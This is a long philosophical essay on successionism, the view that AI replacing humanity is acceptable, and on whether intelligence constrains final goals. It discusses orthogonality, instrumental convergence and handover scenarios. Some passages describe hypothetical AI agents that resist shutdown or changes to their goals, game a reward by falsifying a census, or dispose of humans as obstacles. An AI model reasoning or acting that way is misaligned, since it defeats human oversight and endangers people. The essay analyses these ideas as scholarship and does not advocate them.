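# Does intelligence, or an understanding of it, bear on whether someone wants humanity replaced?

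## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even desirable, for artificial intelligence to replace humanity. In its extreme form, this includes human extinction. The view does not seem to be common, but some who hold it are experts in the technology. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* quotes Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward), as saying that "we should not resist succession". The essayist David A. Price calls people in the industry who are at ease with such an outcome "cheerful apocalyptics", a term that Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* repeats from the Wall Street Journal.

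Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work in developing AI, disagrees with Sutton. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the technology's dangers. When a television interviewer asked him in September 2026 about another researcher's estimate that AI has a greater than 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, he called the figure "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Somebody could accept that estimate and look forward to extinction, but Hinton counts it as a danger. He and Sutton both understand how learning systems work, so a lack of such understanding doesn't explain their disagreement.

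The question is whether knowing a great deal about intelligence, or having a great deal of it, affects whether a person wants humanity replaced. It is difficult partly because disputes on this subject confuse what people expect with what they care about. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, finds both opposing forecasts and opposing evaluations in the dispute over whether AI is humanity's protector or its successor. Two people can agree on every forecast but want different futures, or want the same future but disagree about which policy leads there.

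### Goals, intelligence and understanding

A final goal, or terminal value, is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something she wants because it helps her achieve another goal. The Scottish philosopher Hume gives the classic example in *Sources of Morals*, a modernised text of his eighteenth-century work on ethics. A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will say that illness is painful, but he can't give a reason for hating pain. Exercise and health are therefore instrumental goals for him, and freedom from pain is a final goal.

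Someone can want humanity replaced as a final goal or as a step toward something else, and it can be hard to tell which from the outside. New information is often the best way to find out. For example, a man who runs for his health and a man who simply loves running may both turn up in the same park every morning. If a doctor tells them that running is ruining their knees, the first loses his reason to run, while the second still has his, though he now also has a reason to stop.

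Intelligence is the ability to predict, plan and reach goals across many situations. This definition doesn't specify which goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues, with some caveats, for his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Instrumental rationality is skill and consistency in choosing means to whatever goals one has. Technical understanding of intelligence is knowledge of how minds or learning systems work, such as an AI researcher has.

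Writers on AI often treat intelligence and instrumental rationality as the same thing. This matters little for an idealised machine, but a person can easily have much of one and little of the other. A gifted statistician may want a long life and still smoke forty cigarettes a day. She can predict the effect of smoking on her chances of survival, but she chooses terrible means to her end. Her neighbour, who couldn't make that prediction, gets more of what he wants because he makes modest plans and sticks to them. Neither of them needs technical understanding of how minds work. That is knowledge of a subject, and people can be intelligent or rational without it, just as many farmers farm well without knowing soil chemistry.

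This matters because the evidence concerns different abilities. Arguments about what a superintelligent machine could want concern intelligence, or instrumental rationality, while the disagreement between Sutton and Hinton is between people with technical understanding. Conclusions about one ability don't readily apply to the other. Even if skill in planning puts no limits on a mind's final goals, studying neural networks for thirty years might still change what people care about.

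### Possible, likely, caused, right

Someone who says that intelligence goes together with wanting humanity replaced may mean only that a very capable mind could have that goal. She may mean that a good share of capable minds would have it. She may mean that learning how intelligence works causes people to want replacement. Or she may mean that the goal is right.

Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others. One brilliant person who wants humanity replaced is enough to show that high intelligence and this view can coexist, but not how often they do. A survey might find the view widespread among AI researchers even if their training didn't cause it, because people who already liked the idea of machine successors may be more likely to enter the field. If training did cause the view, it might have done so by weakening their attachment to human beings rather than by revealing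 a moral truth. Even if replacement were right, intelligent minds might rarely want it, since a moral claim can be true without being obvious or attractive to anyone.

Negative findings have the same limits. If no living AI researcher wanted humanity replaced, we would learn something interesting about AI researchers but very little about minds in general, because these researchers are all human and most grew up in families they were fond of.

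The four claims bear on each other a little. If well-informed people who started with quite different values kept arriving at successionism, that would be some evidence for it, but only if we could rule out a shared pressure towards that view, such as a salary, and that would be hard to do.

### Three people who say that the machines will take over

*Final endorsement* means wanting humanity replaced for its own sake. Marta, an imaginary speaker, hopes that machines will replace humanity. When a friend asks what good would come of it, she finds the question odd, much as the man in Hume's example does when asked why he hates pain.

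Idris cares about joy wherever it occurs. He believes that machines will one day feel far more of it than people can, and that people and machines will not be able to share the available energy for long. So he favours replacement. This is *derived endorsement*, which means favouring replacement because of some other value and beliefs about the facts.

*Resigned acceptance* means judging replacement unavoidable and making peace with it, without thinking it good. Joan, for example, works for an AI company and would much prefer that people stay alive and in charge. But she thinks competition between firms and between countries has already made replacement unavoidable, and she has stopped worrying about it.

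All three might say that the machines will take over and that they are fine with it. Now suppose they learn for certain that the machines feel nothing. Idris immediately drops his support for replacement, because his values haven't changed and he still cares about joy. Marta's view stays the same, unless she wanted replacement by *feeling* machines all along, in which case she will say that these are not the ones she meant. Joan never endorsed replacement. She still expects it, and now finds the prospect bleaker. She would change her mind if she learned that people can still stop the takeover, but that would give neither Marta nor Idris a reason to think replacement a worse outcome.

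The news about feelings bears on Idris's position because his argument depends on feelings. Other derived endorsements depend on other premises. Four of the speakers in *Why They Disagree* argue that machines can carry Earth-origin life, and a human legacy with it, beyond the Earth. That alone is not an argument for replacing humans. Someone who came to favour replacement for that reason could keep her position after learning that the machines are unfeeling, but she would have to reconsider if she learned that humans could make the journey themselves.

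Outside thought experiments, people seldom say enough for a listener to classify their view, though a condition they attach sometimes reveals it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, an essay on attitudes to AI in San Francisco, reports overhearing people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. That sounds like derived endorsement, because their approval depends on the replacement being better. Elon Musk is harder to classify. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer's main software). According to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, many readers took him to mean that machines *should* replace the human species. Teslo takes him to have made peace with the possibility.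 Musk would be an endorser on the first reading and closer to Joan on the second, and his sentence is not enough to tell which is correct.

A person can also hold a mix of these attitudes, or move from one to another. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) expects more people to adopt ideologies that present replacement as some mixture of desirable, heroic and inevitable, because such ideologies relieve the distress of thinking about AI's risks. If this is right, someone like Joan might come to share Marta's attitude after some years of discomfort with her own resignation.

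### Dying out, killing, and handing over the decisions

People differ as much in what they endorse as in how they endorse it. Humanity could be replaced without anybody killing anybody. *Eigenism* (2026), a proposal for an ethics that humans and AI systems could share, points out that this might happen if people stand by while economic forces erode human influence. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a forum discussion, raises the possibility of a gradual succession that violates nobody's property rights. For example, families might have fewer children in each generation and leave their wealth in firms that machines run, until the last humans die comfortably in bed. Someone could accept that future and still be as horrified as anyone by a massacre. Killing wrongs living people who want to stay alive, which is a separate matter from whether the minds of the distant future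 should be human.

A gradual replacement can still be involuntary. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has long worked on AI risk, fears that industry will slowly automate until the economy can run entirely without people. A small fraction of humanity would willingly tolerate each stage, but the rest would not have chosen it. Critch expects the last of them to die of pollution, exhausted resources or armed conflict. This process is as gradual as the one with the comfortable beds, but for most people it amounts to being killed slowly.

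In a *handover*, humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI, which is how Teslo describes "handoverism". Her essay opens with an engineer at a large AI laboratory who talks about a handover much as Joan talks about replacement. He tells her that it isn't his preferred outcome, but that he sees no other option once superintelligence exists, and that it is much better than everybody dying, which is what he really fears. Because he fears extinction, it would be a serious mistake to count him among the people who accept humanity's end.

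A handover can occur without anyone intending it. Dean Ball describes one way this could happen in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay that OpenAI published as its author's own view. If a company's AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories, all better than people can, human involvement only slows the business down. The managers and owners then have a strong incentive to give up control. If the same thing happens across the economy, competition pushes humans out of their leading role in commerce, and markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. Humans would no longer be in charge, but Ball leaves open whether they would live very well on the proceeds or matter less and less.

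Giving a machine a job to do is a smaller step than any of these. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks turning governance over to AI is a terrible idea but has mixed views on AI driving a car or designing a cancer drug from start to finish (statement reproduced in full in Mowshowitz, *Being Against Handoverism*, 2026). This distinction can be made more exact with a definition from Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It arranges goals in a hierarchy, where lower-level goals serve higher ones, so a person can lose control at one level and keep it at another. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, has given up the steering but still chooses where to go, whereas after a handover the AI would choose the higher-level goals too.

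Humans may not survive for long in a world that they no longer run. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, considers a related hope, that ordinary people could live alongside "posthumans" (radically enhanced or digital successors), and finds it wholly implausible, arguing that the successors would have no reason to keep a useless species that was using up their resources. If this forecast is correct, people who want coexistence are mistaken about means, because they are working towards an outcome they do not want, but they are still not successionists.

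### The word "successionism"

"Succession" is an old word for one holder of a throne or an estate following another, and Sutton was applying it to AI before "successionism" was in circulation. Critch used the longer word in a 2024 post, "for lack of a better term", to mean "the acceptance of machines as a successor species replacing humanity". His phrasing suggests that he thought he was coining it, though someone may have used it earlier. A successionist in Critch's sense foresees that AI will amount to one or more new species that will bring about human extinction within the lifetimes of people now living, and accepts that outcome. Accepting only that AI will amount to new species does not make someone a successionist in this sense.

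On this definition Joan counts as a successionist, at least if she expects the end soon. That suits Critch's purpose, since he is worried about who will let extinction happen, and it hardly matters to him here whether they are glad or merely resigned. He guesses that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10, feel all right about it. In a later definition from Vox, which Torres quotes, successionists regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir", think it wrong to suppress it, and would hand over the world even if humanity went extinct as a result. This definition excludes Joan, who believes none of these things, but includes someone who expects the handover to take a thousand years. For a question about values, Vox's narrower requirement about beliefs is better, and "successionism" is most useful as a name for judging replacement acceptable or desirable, as distinct from being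 resigned to it.

Torres objects to the term "AI successionism" for a different reason: it covers only people who want new, independent machines to displace humanity. Torres argues that many others in the technology industry also hope posthumans will take over from the biological species, but want to become those posthumans themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. The two groups disagree sharply. Hoping to become a digital mind is a different goal from hoping that digital minds will carry on without you, even if no biological human survives in either case.

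## The argument that any level of intelligence can go with any goal

If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true, two equally brilliant minds could disagree about whether humanity should be replaced or last forever. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that neither determines the other. He qualifies the thesis by saying that it holds "in principle" and for "more or less" any level of intelligence and any final goal.

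"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold complicated motivations. A mind may also need some processing power to connect a motivation to its decisions, rather than just store a description of it. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" limits the thesis to what could exist. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligent part.

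### One planner, several goals

A computer program could make plans by listing the available ones, forecasting what would happen under each, scoring each forecast, and picking the plan with the highest score. Economists call the rule that turns outcomes into scores a *utility function*. Suppose the program is choosing between three plans for the next few centuries, and it forecasts how many billions of humans and AI minds there will be at the end of each. Later it gets better at forecasting and revises its forecasts for two of the plans.

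| Plan | First forecast | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 humans, 1 AI mind | 4 humans, 1 AI mind |
| Shared | 6 humans, 40 AI minds | 6 humans, 40 AI minds |
| Machine | 0 humans, 500 AI minds | 0 humans, 30 AI minds |

If the utility function is *U* = *h*, the number of humans, the plans score 10, 6 and 0 on the first forecast, and the program picks the slow plan. If it is *U* = *m*, the number of AI minds, they score 1, 40 and 500, and the program picks the machine plan. The list of plans, the forecasts and the search for the highest score are the same in both cases, and only the scoring rule differs.

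The better forecast predicts a famine under the slow plan and overheating computers under the machine plan, so both agents now pick the shared plan. The agent that counts humans ends up with 6 billion of them instead of the 4 billion its first choice would have produced, and the agent that counts AI minds ends up with 40 billion instead of 30 billion. Better forecasting has made both agents more effective, but one still counts humans and the other still counts AI minds. An onlooker who saw only their choices might think that greater intelligence had brought their values together.

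Neither of these agents wants humanity replaced for its own sake. The agent that counts AI minds is indifferent to humans, and would not object to keeping them if that didn't reduce the number of AI minds. Marta, the imaginary speaker who simply hopes that machines will take over, needs a different rule, such as one that scores any future with AI minds and no humans as 1 and every other future as 0. An agent following that rule would choose the machine plan on both forecasts.

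An agent can also favour replacement when its rule gives people a high value. Take *U* = *h* + *m*/40, which makes one human worth as much as forty AI minds. On the first forecast the plans score 10.025, 7 and 12.5, so this agent picks the third, which has no humans in it. It is a derived endorser, and on the better forecast it switches to the second plan, because the scores become 4.025, 7 and 0.75.

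Real forecasts come with probabilities, which an agent can take into account by choosing the plan with the highest expected utility. A plan's expected utility is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This rule constrains how an agent pursues its goals, but it is "compatible with any ranking of final outcomes" (Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*).

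The example gives the thesis only limited support, because the program's design separates forecasting from scoring. Anyone who doubts the thesis can reply that minds at least as capable as ours may not be divided this way.

### Bostrom's grounds, with and without moral facts

Bostrom starts from the variety of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains had the same parts and the same kinds of cell. Compared with the full range of possible minds, theirs were very similar. An evolved alien would probably share some of our motives, such as those related to food, injury or offspring, while a machine need not care about any of these. Bostrom finds it easy to conceive of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

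Being able to conceive of something is weak evidence that it could exist, since people can conceive of a largest prime number until they see the proof that there isn't one. Bostrom's argument depends more on his use of "intelligence" to mean skill at planning. A search for good plans can serve any goal, and he sees no reason why being better at the search should limit which goals it can serve.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would acquire certain beliefs, and that those beliefs would motivate it in certain ways. This objection fails if Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also reach any level of intelligence without forming those beliefs. Or its workings might be so alien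 that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, even though it steers the world very effectively.

Suppose moral realism is correct, so some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Suppose also that one of these truths is that wiping out humanity is wrong, and that nobody who fully understands it can fail to be moved by it. Bostrom argues that a machine might still lack whatever faculty a full understanding requires, and plan superbly without it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be excellent at arranging for all his operations to happen on Tuesdays, which is enough to make him intelligent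 in Bostrom's sense.

The defence works partly because the definition is narrow. Someone who insists that a truly intelligent being must care about the right things is using "intelligent" to mean more than skill at planning, and may not disagree with Bostrom about what any actual machine would do. The narrow definition is worth keeping here because a machine that could plan humanity's extinction would be just as dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent.

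The defence also applies whatever the moral facts are. If humanity ought to be replaced by machines, a superb planner might be unmoved by that too. So anyone who expects every very capable mind to do what is right, whether that means protecting people or favouring succession, needs a further argument.

### Armstrong's three steps

Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, tried to show that such minds could exist and that people could build them. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), he begins by admitting that the thesis is false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, or to impress people who want it to be less efficient. He also sets aside goals too complicated to use. An agent could achieve very little if it needed five planets' worth of material to write its goal down, or twenty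 years each time it checked what the goal was. His narrower thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

He starts with theoretical agents. AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical description of an agent that maximises a reward signal. It considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. According to Armstrong, no other agent of this kind beats it by more than a finite constant. The formula works for any reward signal, so someone could give AIXI any measurable goal by pairing that goal with a reward.

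Nobody can build AIXI, because its calculations would never finish. Armstrong therefore imagines an agent with AIXI's impossible resources that has some goal *G* and tries to design a machine that would pursue *G* in the real world. If the agent could succeed, a real machine with goal *G* is possible. Someone who thinks no such machine is possible for some goal has to hold that the agent must fail to design one, and that a human society with a million years and enormous resources would fail too. They also have to hold that no training or evolution could ever produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary. But he points out that most of them follow from the single claim that no efficient machine with goal *G* can exist, so they show how much that claim implies but are not several separate reasons to reject it.

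AIXI is also a limited example because it maximises only its reward. If that reward depended on a census of living humans, AIXI would do just as well by falsifying the census as by keeping people alive. It is therefore better evidence that a very intelligent agent could pursue any reward signal than that one could care about any state of the world.

Armstrong's second step concerns machines of roughly human ability. If people build a machine with a separate utility function, like the planner above, they can swap that function for another, and the thesis is trivially true. Neural networks and human beings don't work like that, so he looks for other ways to support the thesis. People have had an enormous range of goals, from saints to serial killers, and he thinks that if people can build human-level AI at all, they could probably copy any of these goals into a machine and then make it more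 extreme.

He also points out that a person with a gun to her head will work hard for almost any goal the gunman names, and that the gun doesn't make her any less intelligent. A machine could work the same way, with a simple component that checks progress towards *G* and punishes failure, and a capable component that wants only to survive and so does the work. Whether such a machine has *G* as a final goal depends on what having a goal means. Armstrong says that an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points, so a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has ice cream among its goals. This is a sensible standard for predicting what machines will do, but a poor one for finding out what people want, since it would attribute the gunman's goals to his hostage.

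Armstrong's third step is to argue that a superintelligent agent could have any goal *G*. The long process of self-improvement that might be needed to build one may always end in the same few goals, but builders who wanted *G* and suspected that their machine would drift away from it would do everything they could to prevent that. Armstrong also describes an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A human-level agent with goal *G* could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that best serves *G*. Together, the two would make up a superintelligent agent with goal *G*. If that is impossible, then either nobody can build an oracle or its answers are unavailable to agents with certain goals.

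An opponent could reply that a good enough oracle would work out what its questioner was planning and refuse to answer. Armstrong does not claim to have ruled out every reply of this kind. He accepts that his arguments do not prove the thesis for machines that people could build, though he thinks they make it considerably more likely.

### Paperclips for money and paperclips for love

*Orthogonality Thesis*, a page that Yudkowsky and others wrote for the reference site Arbital, makes a simpler argument. Suppose aliens credibly offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips. They would estimate how many each policy would produce and look for a policy that produced a lot, and they would still remember to eat. Now imagine an agent that does the same calculations and acts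 on the results without being paid, because it wants paperclips.

*Orthogonality*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates the argument with tiny titanium cubes. A man who must sell cubes to feed his family does not give up when he finds them boring. For any mind that can work out how to make cubes, there could be another with those calculations "hooked right into the action system". This second mind might get full marks in an ethics exam, since it could calculate which action is morally best, but its actions would depend on a different calculation.

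Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any goal, some possible agent pursues it, unless the goal itself is hopeless, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, and that its task is exactly as hard as working out how to bring about the outcome.

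The number of possible minds supports only the weak form. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible specifications, and a claim that *some* mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true. But this argument works for any property. It also suggests that some mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5, and we wouldn't expect that mind to be good at engineering. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* replies to this objection that preferences differ from arithmetic, because false beliefs about sums lead a mind to make false predictions, while a preference for paperclips doesn't change its predictions.

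Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* argues that an agent can pursue something almost as well as a means as it can for its own sake, because every competent plan is already a long chain of means. This is a reply to the objection that agents that simply loved acquiring resources would outcompete and eliminate agents that acquired them to make paperclips. The paperclip maker lays rails to move titanium to build a probe to find matter. The agent that loves resources does the same, and its chain is only one step shorter, so nearly all of the thinking goes into steps that both agents share.

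The dispute over the strong form is about possible exceptions. According to the Arbital page, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has assigned a significant probability to the possibility that only some goals can remain stable in a powerful machine that reflects on itself. For instance, it might be possible to train such machines reliably only towards goals that concern their own sensory data. In the comments under the page, a reader whom others call Paul, apparently Christiano, objects to a rating of 99 per cent confidence in the thesis. He would consider that figure far too high even if the thesis required an agent to be only half as efficient as its rivals, though he would then call the thesis at least "very likely".

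He also thinks that if the thesis fails, it is much more likely to fail for human values than for the goal of making paperclips. Systems that only want to spread might have a basic advantage, because an agent with any other goal must keep working to stop its own internal processes from multiplying for their own sake. So if orthogonality fails, the most capable minds might tend towards goals that leave people out.

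But a small disadvantage may not matter much. In Paul's rough model, two projects race to control the future, and luck typically raises or lowers each one's productivity by up to a factor of two. A project that is 5 per cent less efficient still wins about 48 per cent of the time.

### Why almost any agent would want to survive

The thesis allows almost any final goal, but Bostrom thinks some *instrumental* goals are fairly predictable. Some things are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this *instrumental convergence*. The goals he lists are survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

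The planner that counts humans and the planner that counts AI minds both have a reason to keep running, because each expects there to be more of what it counts if it is still there to help. Both also have a reason to resist changes to their utility functions. Yudkowsky compares them to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he could foresee that he would then kill people. An agent that counted AI minds would likewise refuse to be changed to care about humans instead, if it expected the change to leave fewer AI minds. This is one reason becoming more intelligent might not improve an agent's values, even if it could rewrite them.

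All of this favours the agent's own survival but not humanity's, because the existence of human beings isn't useful for almost every final goal. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It has an instrumental reason to treat people well while they keep its power stations running, but loses that reason once it expects to calculate more decimals without them. People are then a possible threat and a definite source of matter it could use. A modest goal would not necessarily make the machine safe. An agent whose only goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources afterwards to check that there really were 32.

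The pi calculator would replace humanity without any opinion on whether humanity should be replaced. An agent that aims to keep as many humans alive as possible would value its own survival only as a means to that end. If it learned that hospitals could save more lives with its electricity than it could, it would have reason to switch itself off.

Researchers disagree about how well instrumental convergence predicts an agent's behaviour. Tarsney values a position by the expected utility of the best *lottery* (an assignment of probabilities to final outcomes) that the agent can reach from it. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, it is at least as good for every utility function. But most choices open some possibilities and close others, and then nobody can say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. Tarsney concludes that the idea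 that agents seek power by default has some truth, but may predict little except about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

Thorstad is more sceptical in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The first claim does not establish the other two. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

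He applies this to a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. In the simplest case, an agent can enter one of two rooms, where it can then move around, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. Each state has a reward. Across all the possible ways to redistribute these rewards among the states, entering a room is best at least as often as shutting down, because a room offers more options. This seems to suggest that most agents would resist being switched off.

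Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem favours it over both rooms. So either there is an easy way to make most agents harmless, or counting redistributions is a bad guide to what agents will do. An actual agent maximises the rewards it has, and the theorem does not show which rewards those are likely to be.

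The bank example works because Thorstad has scruples as well as a use for money. A machine with comparable scruples might leave humanity alone even if it found power very useful. The orthogonality thesis allows for both such a machine and one without scruples.

### From possible to likely

Each point on Bostrom's graph stands for an agent that could exist, but the graph doesn't show how many agents there are, or ever will be, at any point. Similarly, a paint factory can mix any colour, but knowing this is almost no help in predicting the colour of the next car. Most cars on the road are white, black or grey, because colour depends on what buyers like and what manufacturers offer.

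The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Readers can easily mistake it for the much stronger claim that an agent's intelligence is no guide at all to its goals, because statisticians often call uncorrelated quantities orthogonal. The stronger claim would be false if, say, almost everyone who built powerful AI succeeded in giving it kindly goals, even though unkind superintelligences remained possible. It would also be false if the methods that produce the most capable machines happened to favour some particular goal, kindly or not.

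Armstrong's wording moves a little in this direction when he defends the claim that, for machines people could actually build, high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on final goals. His arguments give this claim some support if it is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but they do not show that the two are unrelated among the machines people will build. Armstrong says that designers will aim at a narrow part of the range, and that for them the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals. *Orthogonality* likewise treats the difficulty of giving an AI one goal or another as a separate matter.

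Bostrom thinks it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that cares about human welfare. This may be right, but it doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis, and it needs evidence from training actual AI systems.

### Goals that nobody chose

People get their goals, and much of their intelligence, from evolution and upbringing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden", arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Whatever this implies for machines, it is a fair description of children, who learn faces before arithmetic.

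People also cannot choose new final goals at will. In a dialogue in *Orthogonality*, one bird reminds another that he cannot will himself to prefer chocolate seed to vanilla, even though no fact outside him makes vanilla tastier. Much the same is probably true of a human successionist and of someone horrified by the idea of replacing humanity. Both can examine the arguments, but neither can simply decide to find the other's preferred future attractive.

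According to the thesis, then, a very intelligent person can want humanity to be replaced or to continue without having reasoned badly about means or missed anything. How common each view is depends on facts about human beings in particular. Nearly all of them descend from creatures that looked after their young, which gives some reason to expect that most people, whatever their intelligence, will want their children to live.

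Human goals can also change in a way that the planner's cannot. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child although they don't particularly like children, correctly predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. Forecasts affect the planner's scores, but nothing affects its scoring rule, whereas years of close attention to something can change what a person cares about. A researcher who spends her career developing machines may become attached to them, which would be more like the parents' change than like an improvement in her planning.

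## Whether reason can judge final goals

Bostrom's thesis is about skill at planning. It leaves open whether an excellent planner could be irrational because of her final goals. Philosophers discuss this question as part of *practical reason*, which is reasoning about what to do rather than what to believe.

Marta hopes, for its own sake, that machines will replace humanity. To make her a good test case, we can assume that she wants no human beings left at the end, knows all the relevant facts about people and machines, thinks clearly, isn't depressed and has no grudge against anyone. Most people would call her goal appalling, but whether she has also made a mistake of reasoning is a separate question.

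### Hume's scratched finger

Hume would say that she has made no such mistake. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion, by which he means any desire or emotion.

Hume recognises two kinds of reasoning. Reasoning about abstract relations, as in arithmetic, affects what people do only by helping them with something they already want. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. People learn how to get or avoid things by reasoning about causes, but the information makes no difference to someone who cares about neither the cause nor the effect. Hume thinks only an impulse can hold back another impulse, and since reason supplies no impulses of its own, it can't hold back a passion.

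He also argues that passions can't be false. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but Hume thinks his anger doesn't refer to anything, any more than his height does. So we can call a passion unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it's delicious will stop longing for it when he learns that it isn't. Without such an error, Hume says, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease.

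The comparison with height is hard to accept, because people are usually angry *at* somebody and Marta's hope is certainly about humanity. But Hume's conclusion doesn't depend on it, because beliefs and desires also differ in what philosophers call their direction of fit. Ridge (2005), in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, explains that if someone believes something that isn't so, her belief needs to change, whereas if she desires something that isn't so, the world does. The existence of eight billion people refutes the belief that humanity has died out, but not Marta's hope that it will.

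Hume could still find Marta monstrous without accusing her of bad reasoning, because he thought that we judge people's characters by feeling. He could also explain why we are tempted to accuse her of it. Some desires, including benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. On this view, someone who says that reason forbids extinction may be expressing a fondness for children. Likewise, an engineer who talks calmly about humanity's end may sound reasonable, but his calm is no evidence that he has reasoned well.

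### What Marta already cares about

The British philosopher Bernard Williams developed Hume's view in 1979. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing desires, loyalties and projects could motivate her to do it. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin has no reason to drink from the bottle, though he thinks he does. Williams counted correcting false beliefs as part of deliberation, as Hume might have, but he also included imagination. Someone who vividly pictures an outcome may no longer want it.

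This makes the answer depend on the rest of Marta's character. Suppose she loves her brother but has only thought of extinction as a line on a graph reaching zero. She knows that he would die too, but has never dwelt on it. If an hour of imagining his death would turn her against her goal, she already has a reason to oppose it. But if nothing she cares about would turn her against it, then according to Williams she has no reason to want humanity to survive. Other people could still call her cruel, but it would be false to say that she had overlooked a reason of her own.

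Many philosophers find this hard to believe. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* mentions a similar complaint about a related theory, that someone who could save a drowning child and lose nothing by it surely has a reason to do so, whether or not he thinks he does. A defender of Williams can reply that we may condemn a man who refuses, and make him help if we can, even though he has not reasoned badly.

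### What consistency rules out

Even if we can't use reason to judge one goal by itself, we might be able to use it to judge whether a person's goals are consistent with each other. Decision theorists have worked out exactly what this consistency requires. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, like the planners described earlier. The conditions apply to *prospects*, which are outcomes or gambles between them.

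- **Completeness:** for any two prospects, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, then she is indifferent between B and some gamble between A and C.
- **Independence:** if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that might give her A to an otherwise identical gamble that might give her B.

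Marta can satisfy all of them. Suppose she scores a future with only machines as 1, a future that people and machines share as 0.3, and a future with only people as 0, and always picks the prospect with the highest expected score. She can compare any two prospects because each has a score, and her preferences can't go round in a circle because they follow the order of the scores. She is indifferent between the shared future and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the machine future and a 70 per cent chance of the human one, since both score 0.3. If we add the same 10 per cent risk of ending up with the human future to both the machine future and the shared one, their scores fall to 0.9 and 0.27, and she still prefers the machine future.

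A general proof also shows that consistency doesn't favour survival. If someone's preferences meet the four conditions and rank survival above extinction, then reversing all of them, which amounts to multiplying all her scores by −1, gives preferences that also meet the conditions but rank extinction above survival.

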